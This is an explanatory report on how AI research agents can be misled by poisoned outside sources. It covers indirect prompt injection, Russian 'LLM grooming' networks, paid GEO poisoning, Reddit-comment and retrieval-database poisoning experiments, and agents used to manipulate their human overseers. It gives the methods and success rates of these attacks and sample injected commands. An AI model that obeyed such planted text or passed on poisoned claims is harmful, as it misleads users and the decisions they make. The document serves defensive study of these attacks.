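# AI agents that read outside sources: disinformation and manipulated decisions

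## How agents use outside information and where it can be manipulated

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as web search, files or payments. Much of what an agent reports comes from outside the model, from sources such as news sites, encyclopedia articles, forum threads, an organisation's own files and live data feeds. Strangers write most of that material. Anyone who can change it can change what the agent concludes, without access to the model.

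Misleading pages can manipulate agents in much the same way that propaganda, scams and planted news stories manipulate people. But an agent can read far more pages than a person would, usually unsupervised, and a misleading page may be one of dozens of sources behind its finished answer. The resulting errors matter most when the answers inform decisions about war, diplomacy or elections.

### From a question to an action

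Definitions of an agent vary. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, an OECD summary of an expert report, describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their surroundings with some autonomy and use tools to reach a goal. It uses "agentic AI" only for groups of coordinated agents that divide up a long task and run with little human supervision.

Retrieval means fetching outside text and adding it to the model's working input, the text the model processes as it writes. The simplest retrieval systems do this once per question and draw on a curated collection. A search agent writes its own queries, searches the web and answers from the pages it finds. A deep-research agent plans many rounds of searching and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* mentions hundreds of sources and tasks that take tens of minutes.

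A foreign ministry official might ask such an agent whether a nine-day-old ceasefire between two neighbouring states is holding. She must decide by evening whether a relief convoy should cross the ceasefire line.

The agent starts by turning her question into searches for reported violations since the signing, statements by the monitors, casualty counts, and troop movements. According to OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool, the model decides whether to search. It can run a query, open a page, or look for a passage within a page. A reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers) can also refine its searches as it reads. A developer can limit the tool to up to 100 web domains, or block up to 100. Otherwise, a search engine that the ministry does not control determines which pages come back and in what order.

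The agent then opens some of the results, and their text enters its working input alongside the official's request. What it reads also shapes what it looks for next. If the third page reports shelling at a border village, for example, the agent might search for the village by name and find more pages from whoever published the report. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University, identifies this loop as the weakness specific to the planning stage, because retrieved content can steer the research as well as supply its facts.

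The agent next weighs the evidence. According to Luo and colleagues, most existing systems have no separate procedure for judging credibility and rely on the model's implicit sense of which source is authoritative, which claims agree with one another and which are recent. Agreement is a poor guide when the sources are not independent, for example if four news sites report the shelling but all copied the same anonymous post.

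The agent attaches citations to its brief, which give the official a limited way to check its claims. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model often consults more pages than it cites, and developers can request the full list separately. A page can therefore influence the brief without being cited. A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement in which only about half of the sentences from generative search engines were fully supported by their cited sources. Products have changed a good deal since then, so the figure is better treated as a reason for caution about citations in general than as a current error rate.

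The last stage is action. Deep-research agents mostly read, and they do harm mainly through their reports, but Luo and colleagues point out that recent products also send emails, fill in forms and write code. In the example, the official might read that the ceasefire has collapsed and hold the convoy back. If the ministry has connected the agent to the mail system, the agent might send the stop order to the drivers itself.

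An outsider can interfere with this sequence in several ways. The easiest is to publish a page and hope that agents find it. An attacker with more access can edit a page that agents already fetch often, such as a forum thread or an encyclopedia entry, and benefit from its credibility. One with still more access can insert an entry directly into the search results through an advertising slot or a compromised search service. Luo and colleagues also list an attacker who controls part of the supply chain, such as the software that fetches pages or a sub-agent that does some of the reading, but they found no study of that case among the 34 they examined.

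### Deceived agents and false information

People use the phrase "AI disinformation" for two different problems. In the first, a user has an agent write propaganda, and the readers are the victims. In the second, a user asks an honest question and a third party misleads the agent, so the user is the victim. This section covers the second problem. The two problems can overlap, since propaganda written with one model may turn up in another model's search results, but their remedies have little in common. For example, training a model to refuse propaganda requests does not protect a user who asks an honest question. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is relevant here because of what agents retrieve from it, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the text.

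Sources also define the terms for false information differently. The United Nations' *Countering Disinformation* uses "misinformation" only for inaccurate information spread by accident and "disinformation" for inaccurate information spread to deceive and do serious harm, though it notes that no definition is universally accepted. A United Nations policy brief also distinguishes the two by intent, and adds that misinformation can stem from disinformation, as when people pass on a planted falsehood in good faith. This report uses "misinformation" more broadly, for any false content regardless of intent, and "disinformation" for the deliberate kind.

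The wider usage, which doesn't depend on intent, suits agents because they can read a text but seldom know the motive behind it. A villager who mistakes a quarry blast for artillery and an intelligence officer who invents an attack may publish the same sentence. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) orders misleading documents by intent. Rumours that nobody designed to fool anyone come first, followed by satire, which is false on purpose but not meant to deceive, and then ordinary disinformation. Last is what he calls "botbait", material made specifically to fool AI agents. His example is fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human shoppers not to buy, so that only bots do. He expects botbait to become more common as agents spread, partly because people may have fewer scruples about cheating a machine.

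### Instructions and data

Schlichtkrull sorts attacks on language models by two criteria. The first is whether the attacker addresses the model directly, as its user, or indirectly, through material the agent finds. The second is whether the attack works by giving the model an instruction or by giving it false or slanted data. The table lists his four types and summarizes his examples.

| | Direct: the attacker is the user | Indirect: the agent finds the attacker's material |
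|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Classic prompt injection: a user orders the model to play a character without rules and then asks for a weapon recipe | Indirect prompt injection: a cooking recipe breaks off into a command to send bitcoin to a stranger's wallet |
| **Data** | Persuasive adversarial prompt: a user wraps the request for a weapon recipe in a story about a grandmother's bedtime tales | Attack by content: a page falsely promises free flights for life to anyone who first sends bitcoin |

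Two imaginary airline advertisements show how similar the two indirect types look in writing. Both offer a ticket for £100. One tells the reader to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, which is an instruction. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The agent should take this offer if the seller will keep the promise, but it is an attack if the seller is lying, and the wording doesn't show which is true.

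The same holds for the ceasefire. One planted page might contain a command telling any AI system that reads it to report a collapse. Another might describe a bombardment that never took place, with a date, place and casualty count. A filter that looks for commands might catch the first page, but the invented bombardment reads like any other news item. To reject it, the agent would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the monitors' log or a reporter in the village. An attacker can also put a false report and a command on the same page.

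Making agents ignore what they read would not solve the problem. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability "a feature, not a bug", and the example supports him. No model's training data covers a ceasefire signed nine days ago, so an agent that discounted outside reports could tell the official nothing about it. The difficulty is working out which reports should change the agent's answer.

*AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, divides hostile material into six classes according to the part of the agent's work that it targets. Content injection traps target perception by placing commands in a page's code or images, where human visitors do not see them. Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, largely through loaded wording, framing and borrowed authority. Cognitive state traps corrupt an agent's memory, the documents it draws on or the examples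 it learns from, so their effects can outlast a single session. Behavioural control traps use explicit commands to make the agent take actions that its user never authorised, such as leaking private data. Systemic traps exploit the behaviour of many agents at once, as when a fabricated financial report sets off a wave of automated selling. Human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to manipulate its human overseer, for instance by having it produce technical summaries so bland that a tired reviewer approves them. Franklin and colleagues describe the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical than the rest. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper's more cautious wording is the better guide, because its support for human-in-the-loop traps consists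 of one incident report and an argument that such attacks are possible.

### From a planted page to a changed decision

For the false bombardment to stop the convoy, the agent has to retrieve the planted page. It then has to believe the claim, which for a machine means only that the brief states the bombardment as fact or rests its conclusion on it. And somebody, whether the official or the agent itself, has to act on the claim and so decide differently from how they would have decided without it. The chance of a manipulated decision is the product of the chances at each step:

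P(manipulated decision) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, once retrieved) × P(acted on, once believed)

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that the agent retrieves the page in 60% of runs, believes the claim in half of the runs in which it has retrieved the page, and that a false brief changes the decision one time in five. Then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

Out of 1,000 such briefings, the agent would read the page in 600 and repeat the claim as true in 300, and the decision would change in 60. These figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

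The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so a high rate at one step does not establish a high rate of harm. Suppose a laboratory finds that an agent believes the false page in 90% of trials. With the other two invented numbers unchanged, the chance of a manipulated decision rises from 6% to 10.8%. If the page is obscure and the agent finds it in only one run in 100, the same 90% rate gives a chance of 0.18%, or about two briefings in 1,000.

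Published experiments mostly measure one or two of the steps. In Schlichtkrull's, for example, the search has already returned the false document when the test begins, so the results don't measure how often an agent would find it. An experiment by Luo and colleagues comes closer to covering retrieval and belief together. They changed about 13 words on a single page that agents often fetch, in a simulated setting with open-source research agents. The agents retrieved the page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. These citations don't establish belief, since a report can cite a page in order to doubt it, and the experiment didn't include an official reading the report.

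Hidden commands show a similar gap. Franklin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simple planted instructions partly took over web agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but achieved the attacker's full goal much less often. The middle step here depends on whether the agent obeys an instruction rather than whether it believes the content. The agent may carry out the harmful act at once, before any person has read anything, so the last factor depends more on the agent's permissions than on anyone's judgement.

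It would be a mistake to fill the gaps by multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by a belief rate from another, because both rates depend on the page, agent and question. An edit to a trusted encyclopedia article may raise the chances of both retrieval and belief, whereas a crude fake stuffed with search terms may rank well but fail to convince the agent. Luo and colleagues ask researchers to state what each attacker can do and knows, because success rates from different studies are not comparable without this information. None of the 34 studies they examined tested poisoning from end to end on a commercial product.

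Even a small chance of manipulation per briefing can add up. If the official asks for a fresh briefing every morning for 30 days, and each carries an independent 6% chance of a manipulated decision, the chance of at least one is about 84%. Real briefings would not be independent, because a planted page that ranks well today will probably rank well tomorrow, and for other ministries too. Failures would therefore tend to cluster, with several officials misled by the same page in the same week.

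## How manipulated material reaches an agent's search results

People who plant manipulated pages rarely control the search engine that agents use. They can publish so many pages that some appear in search results, or write pages that answer questions few others cover. They can also place the material on a site with a better reputation, or in a comment on a page that agents already read. Some companies sell placement in AI answers. If an agent searches an organisation's own files, anyone who can add a file can plant manipulated material there.

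### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency for detecting foreign digital interference, mapped the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in *Portal Kombat* (2024). It started from one French-language site and followed shared servers, page templates and icons to at least 193 sites. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013 onwards, mostly carries local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites, for Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities, appeared in 2022 after the full-scale invasion. The remaining five went live in June 2023 and target readers in Western countries that support Ukraine, including France, Germany and the United States.

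The sites only republish posts from Russian and pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies and notices from local institutions, apparently using automatic translation. One French article turned the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "The Column".

Copying takes little effort, so the output is large. The five Western-facing sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023, or about 1,700 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports more than 3.6 million articles for 2024 and credits the figure to the American Sunlight Project, a Washington non-profit. That would be nearly 10,000 a day. The American Sunlight Project's press release gives a lower figure, "at least 3 million" a year. Both figures are counts of articles rather than distinct stories, and many of the articles are presumably translations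 of the same few sources.

Few people read these sites. The five Western-facing ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and the French one had 10,700. If they were still publishing at the summer's rate, that is roughly three visits per article. The French site's Telegram channel had 119 subscribers that December.

Within weeks of the French report exposing the network, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) found that it had expanded significantly in the European Union. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* later put the total at about 150 sites. The French report counted 193, but that included sites that were already offline, so the two totals are a poor measure of growth.

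### Data voids

Volume alone doesn't put a page at the top of the results. When VIGINUM's analysts searched for broad terms such as "France Ukraine", the network's French site was not among the first results. It ranked much higher for narrow queries about current events. On 20 October 2023, it was Google's first result for "leader palestine syndicate".

That query was close to a data void, a question on which so little reliable material exists that a few bad pages dominate the results. A propaganda site has to outrank hundreds of pages to be seen on a subject covered by 500 competent articles, but it may reach the first page without any effort when there are only three.

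An invented event creates its own data void, because nobody else has a reason to write about it. In the ceasefire example, a search for the ceasefire as a whole will mostly return pages from monitors and news agencies. But a search for last night's shelling of one border village may return only pages that claim it happened, since the monitors don't publish a notice for every village where nothing occurred. The void closes when somebody checks the claim and publishes a denial, which may be days after the official has made her decision.

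Deep-research agents may be more exposed to this problem than people are, because they run narrow follow-up searches, and the French site did well on searches of that kind. This is an inference from how the agents work, since the French tests used an ordinary search engine without an agent.

Voids can also last for years. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, gives the example of the false Russian claim about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories. Russian outlets have repeated it for years and others have written little about it, so Russian pages make up an outsized share of what a model can find or learn on the subject.

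### What the network's operators intend

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication intended to shape what language models learn or retrieve. DFRLab considers that the Pravda network "almost certainly" has this purpose. The network republishes content automatically in many languages, works to rank in search engines, gives web crawlers a full directory of its pages, and has few human readers. Its purpose is inferred from these known facts. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that the network does not need a human audience because it can wait for automated systems to collect its articles.

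The argument is reasonable, but there are other explanations. Sites that want human visitors also use search optimisation and crawler directories, and an operation with few readers may still have wanted them. The oldest sites date from 2013, long before chatbots searched the web, so chatbots can't have been the reason for the basic design. VIGINUM described an effort to reach a wide audience and to make the invasion look good to Western populations. None of these reports quotes an order or a planning document from the network's operators that mentions AI. Audits of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims don't show whether the operators intended that result.

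Claims that the network's articles are entering training data need similar care. The American Sunlight Project called this a "likelihood", whereas the Alliance for Securing Democracy states it as fact. DFRLab looked for evidence in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, still a tiny number compared with the two billion or so pages in each monthly release.

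A model isn't necessarily trained on every page in the archive. DFRLab tested whether a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without chat training could complete known articles from their openings. The model reproduced a Russian state television article about the laboratories almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. The test could not cover the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

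A developer who finds that a web-searching agent is retrieving pages from a propaganda site can block the site the same day. But if a model learned the site's false claims in training, DFRLab argues that the only full remedy is to retrain it.

### Laundering through respectable sites

Blocking a site works less well once other sites repeat its claims. Information laundering means passing a claim through more reputable outlets until its origin is hard to see. VIGINUM documented a small case on French Wikipedia, where somebody created an article about a naval operation in the Red Sea on 22 December 2023. The next day, another user cited two pages from the Pravda network's French site, both copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels. An agent that blocks the network's domains could still read the Wikipedia article.

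Manipulated material can also get in through press releases. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread Chinese state media under other names. Common Crawl had archived many of their sites, but the archived pages that the researchers checked contained no article text, because the sites load it with a script that the archive's crawler doesn't run. The same sites also host paid press releases as plain text, which the crawler can read. Llama reproduced one of these almost verbatim, an advertisement from China's state broadcaster for a documentary about the Iraq War. The difference seems to have been an accident of web design, and the firms could easily make their articles readable to the crawler too.

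### The "Projects 2026" documents

Leaked files provide direct evidence that the planners of another Russian operation had AI systems in mind. The news site Delfi Estonia obtained several dozen internal files that point to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow public relations firm under US, British and EU sanctions. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) reported on them for Delfi and the investigative network OCCRP in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked files for Bloomberg News in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

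One file, titled "Projects 2026", lists eight projects, including altered copies of Wikipedia for Germany and Armenia. Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, an English translation of the file, gives the same monthly targets for both copies: edit 100 articles, carry out 200 promotions in search engines, and "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles. The figure 500 appears beside the last target, but it is unclear from the file what it counts or what the training involves. An outside firm can't retrain a commercial model, so "train" may mean publishing pages for crawlers to collect, or feeding them to chatbots in conversation.

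Some of the reporting makes the plan sound further along than the translated file does. Baker and Bengani write that 200,000 pages had been created for Germany. According to the translation, the servers were running and a database held over 200,000 pages, but the agency was still assembling the content. Most of the pages may be unaltered copies of Wikipedia articles, and the agency would alter only 1,200 articles a year at 100 edits a month. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* gives the editing target as about 500 articles a month, a number apparently taken from the line about AI training.

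The leak is probably genuine. Baker and Bengani used old internet address records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the files' screenshots had existed, almost all on one Russian server address that also appears in the documents. European officials and researchers who know the agency's earlier leaked files also found this leak convincing. Authorship is less certain, because Laine and colleagues caution that many files name no author, so a given plan might come from the agency, the Russian presidential administration or somewhere else.

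Parts of the plan seem to have gone ahead. Baker and Bengani found three sites, registered in January 2026, with Russian-language pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. One page on the Armenian diaspora omitted the original's references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The leaked proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and one site's hosting company had an office there. The provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the main target of the Armenian campaign, decisively won an election.

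Neither investigation reports an AI answer that drew on the copied encyclopedias. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Baker and Bengani that copies of Wikipedia rarely last, because they lack the editors to stay up to date. An agent might still retrieve an outdated copy that ranked well for a narrow question. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, worried most about smaller languages, for which AI companies may have too few specialists to notice manipulative sources.

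The same file describes a fake research institute whose website, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", rewrites work from established journals to suit the Kremlin. One of its articles summarised a paper presented at a French institute and added the conclusion that Europe faces a political and economic crisis, which the paper did not say. Attributing the added claim to a real paper makes it look more credible.

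### Paid placement in AI answers

Businesses use some of the same methods to sell products. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing pages so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend them. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as stating a product's specifications clearly. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) distinguishes this benign form from what people in China call "poisoning", in which a seller floods the web with false information to create the appearance of a consensus.

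China's state television showed how fake articles can influence AI recommendations in its annual consumer-protection programme on 15 March 2026. An industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with impossible specifications. He used a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, which, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), was sold openly on a Chinese e-commerce platform. The program generated more than ten promotional articles with invented user reviews and posted them online. 聯合新聞網's *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料*, a Taiwanese report on the programme, says that an AI model was recommending the wristband two hours later, and that after three days and 11 more articles, two models ranked it near the top.

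CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's English-language channel, supports the general picture by describing providers that are paid to publish large numbers of promotional articles on major platforms so that AI systems present advertising as a standard answer. The wristband, though, is a single staged case. *Vụ 'đầu độc AI' gây phẫn nộ ở Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report in Thanh Niên, notes that the programme did not name the chatbots, and none of the accounts includes the number of failed attempts. In a controlled test of research agents, Luo and colleagues found GEO nearly ineffective. Both results can be right, because they come from different systems and different amounts of planted material, but together they rule out any general success rate.

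Nobody seems to know how large the trade is. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* quotes the research firm iiMedia, which put China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan, or about $5.1 billion, in 2025. Another firm, Analysys, put it at about $36 million, according to Thanh Niên. iiMedia's figure is about 140 times Analysys's, so the two firms must be counting very different things.

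The programme did not end the business. Three months later, 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, found that the business had attracted new customers and that providers that had offered to influence a model's answers now advertised "source management". For a typical job, a provider chooses the AI platforms and keywords, works out narrower search phrases about the product's features and uses, and places articles that match them. It asks the chatbots the same questions before and after, and the job counts as done if the brand now appears. A small brand faces less competition on the narrower phrases, which serve the same purpose as the Pravda network's niche queries.

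China's advertising industry issued a five-part standard in September 2026. The standard covers what a GEO contract may promise and where optimisation becomes manipulation, according to Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*. In October the AI company DeepSeek opened its search service to developers and said that the service filters out GEO manipulation. The commentator 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, welcomed the move but pointed out that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can recognise every case.

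### Editing pages that agents already read

Anyone can add a comment to a popular forum thread instead of building a site and getting it to rank. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested how well this works against research agents, and named the method Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). Luo and colleagues describe the same method in their survey, but Zhang and colleagues, not the Peking University team, ran the experiment with 13 added words.

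One study gave three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 practical topics, such as antivirus software, cryptocurrency, and how to cancel a broadband contract. Pages that the public can edit or add to made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages. Wikipedia was one of five platforms that together supplied only 6% to 9%, so the results are mainly about Reddit.

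An agent that runs dozens of searches can still retrieve the same few pages repeatedly. All three agents sent their searches to Google, which on these topics ranks a few community threads highly for almost any wording. A long thread about cancelling a contract, for example, is relevant to questions about fees, phone numbers and deadlines. Zhang and colleagues measured this overlap with a recurrence score, the share of questions on a topic for which an agent retrieves a given page. One YouTube video scored 100% because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 wordings of a question about two vacuum cleaners. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a public page that came up for more than one question. The overlap was greatest for cancelling a contract, and there was almost none for weight-loss supplements.

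An attacker can therefore choose a page without knowing what anyone will ask. Zhang and colleagues picked the public page that each agent had retrieved most often on a topic and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or service. They changed only the copy that reached the agent, not the live page. Reddit blocks simple attempts to fetch its pages, so the agents normally saw only the search engine's preview of about 25 words for a Reddit page, and the added text made up a large part of what they read.

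| Share of runs, one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this figure. In the detailed results, that range comes from the last row of the table, which gives the chance that a report named the invented product once the system had received the text. Across all runs, the product appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. For Co-STORM, the chance of receiving the text was 0.606 and the chance of then naming the product was 0.506, so the product appeared in about 31% of all reports (0.606 × 0.506).

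Planting more text made the attack more effective, and surrounding it with more genuine text did little to protect the agents. With three altered pages instead of one, the product appeared in 33% to 46% of reports. When the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, they named it in 30% to 53% of the runs that received the text, although the planted words were at most 4% of what they had retrieved. The agents often recommended an invented roadside-assistance company but were less likely to recommend an invented cryptocurrency, which they never named in more than 30% of the runs that received the planted text.

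These rates come from conditions fairly favourable to the attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Zhang and colleagues chose the target pages from the agents' own search records, and no moderator had a chance to delete the comment. They also promoted unknown products, which is easier than contradicting what other sources report. However, they put the text at the end of the page, where an agent is least likely to read it. They didn't attack commercial products, because that would have meant publishing false text on the live web, but they counted those products' citations. Public pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and only 0.4% in OpenAI's, though OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them.

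After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said they were already seeing attempts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities through Co-STORM. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

The obvious response is to exclude public pages altogether. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the attack became impossible. The average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the agent ran no extra searches to replace them. An automated grader's score for the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585. These losses are very small, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that exclusion degrades the reports. They argue that the grader's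 scores mostly reflect good writing and wouldn't show the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible, but they didn't test this with human readers. The harm from exclusion probably depends on the question. A person choosing a restaurant loses something without local opinion. The official in the ceasefire example might do well to exclude Reddit, but would lose important evidence if the only witness in the village had posted there.

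Wikipedia's editors can correct a page as well as falsify it, but they don't always notice false material. Zhang and colleagues cite a contributor to Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade.

### Planting documents in a private collection

Many organisations also have agents answer from their own files, such as reports, manuals and past correspondence. In the usual design, software converts the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the few documents closest to the question. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a planted document can control the answer only if it is similar enough to the question for the system to retrieve it and then leads the model to the answer the attacker chose.

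A manipulated document must be retrieved and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer, and it can easily do one without the other. A copy of the question would match it almost perfectly but contain no answer. A detailed false report of shelling might mislead the model but never be retrieved, because its wording is too far from the official's question. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to produce the answer. With five such texts per question in a database of millions of texts, the system gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

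This was an early result, and the conditions favoured the attacker. Each set of texts targeted one question that the attacker knew in advance. If a system passes only five documents to the model, five planted texts can fill every place and leave no genuine documents. The attacker could also write to the database, which Zhang and colleagues say is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. Luo and colleagues add that much of this research assumes the attacker knows the retrieval system's internal settings, although Zou and colleagues also tested an attacker who did not.

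Later tests that dropped some of these advantages found lower rates. Zhang and colleagues measured 22% to 37% for an attacker who did not control retrieval and had to cover a whole topic with one altered page. The studies also measured different outcomes, since a report can name an invented product among several real ones, whereas Zou and colleagues counted only cases where the model gave the attacker's answer. The gap between 90% and 37% therefore doesn't measure how much safer the open web is.

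How easily an attacker can plant material in a private collection depends largely on who can add to it. If the foreign ministry's archive automatically files every report that arrives by email, an outsider can plant five documents by emailing them. If an archivist checks each report with the office that supposedly sent it, the attacker has to deceive the archivist first.

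## Why agents believe false pages

In experiments, agents usually believe a false page when it is their only source. They believe it less often when they also see accurate pages, though the rate varies greatly with the model and with the software that runs the searches. A false page can do harm even when the agent doesn't believe it, because the conflict with other pages may leave the agent unable to answer.

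### What an agent has to go on

Suppose the agent preparing the ceasefire brief retrieves a page reporting that shells hit a border village overnight. The search engine returned the page because it names the village and the night in the official's question, but someone who invented the attack could include the same details. The page may also read like a news agency report, with a time, a place and a casualty count. Language models can write in that style on request.

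To judge a page, an agent can check who published it, but it usually sees only a web address, a title and a description of the author, all chosen by the publisher. It can also check whether other pages agree, but agreement is weak evidence if the pages copied one another. Finally, it can compare the claim with what the model learned in training. If a page reports that a village was shelled last night, the training data may show that the village lies within artillery range, which makes the report plausible, but it can't show whether the shelling happened.

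These clues have some value, because established newspapers have recognisable web addresses and a real bombardment tends to produce several independent reports. But all of them are easy to imitate, and an agent often has no better evidence.

### Why wording is not enough

A filter that examines only the text of a claim must give "Shells hit the village at 3 a.m." the same verdict on Tuesday and Wednesday, even if the claim is true on only one of those days. Schlichtkrull cites research on fake-news detectors that had this problem, because a language model can write false claims in the style of true ones.

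Some lies are easier to catch than others. One of Schlichtkrull's test documents advertises an investment fund that returns 8% to 12% a month, which compounds to roughly 150% to 290% a year. A reader who knows what funds normally earn will reject the advertisement, but a reader without that knowledge may not, because it is fluent and professional.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the agent would need to know. Suppose that shelling hits the village on 2% of nights, that a real attack produces a page like this one 80% of the time, and that such a page appears by mistake on 1% of quiet nights. Then

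P(shelling, given the page) = (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 62%

Now suppose a propagandist publishes the same page on 20% of quiet nights. Replacing 0.01 with 0.20 lowers the answer to about 7.5%. Because the text is identical in both cases, the agent needs the source's track record or evidence from elsewhere to tell them apart.

An agent that no page could persuade would stay at 2%. Propaganda wouldn't fool it, but it would also miss every real bombardment. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what such an agent would lose. The study gave two models quiz questions that require combining facts from several documents. On one set, Qwen3-Max answered 90% correctly with access to a document collection and 25% from its training alone. On another set, it answered 92% correctly with the documents and 74% without them. These questions concern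 settled facts that a model might have learned in training, so the loss would be greater for a ceasefire signed nine days ago.

### One false document and nothing to compare it with

Schlichtkrull tested the simplest case. He had Claude Opus 4 draft 60 fictional scenarios, ten each for charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products, then edited them by hand to make them plausible. Each prompt described a user's task, supplied a misleading text that the model had supposedly found while researching, and asked for a yes or no on whether to pass it on to the user.

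The 19 models passed on between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, and two Cohere models and a small Google model shared the highest. The paper reports an average of 90.0% in politics, but the rates it lists for the 19 models average 88.9%.

Fake charity appeals succeeded 99.5% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all ten charity appeals but rejected all ten healthcare documents. Schlichtkrull argues that charity fraud is a special weakness because users want to give quickly after a disaster, before reliable evidence is available. That may be true in practice, but it can't explain this result, because the models couldn't look for evidence in any of the six fields. A likelier reason is that nothing in a model's training contradicts a plausible appeal from an unknown charity, whereas its training may well contradict a dubious cure.

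Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, adding a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table gives results for five of the models and the average for all 19, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Share of false documents passed on | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
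| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for every model. One possible reason is that a refutation only adds a competing claim, while a warning about the source gives the model a reason to discount the original one.

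These reductions are probably larger than a working agent would achieve. Schlichtkrull wrote the checks himself, so they were always correct, and he placed them directly below the false text. An agent would have to suspect the document, search for evidence and recognise it. He proposes that agents do this routinely, but notes that current fact-checking systems judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims correctly.

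The rates without help have limits too. The scenarios were invented, and the yes-or-no question left no clear way to pass a document on with a warning. More importantly, Schlichtkrull reports no results for true documents, so a model that rejected everything would score a perfect 0%. This makes it hard to interpret his observation that smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 accepted 78.3% of the documents and the 405-billion-parameter version accepted 95.0%, but the smaller model may just reject more documents, whether they are true or false.

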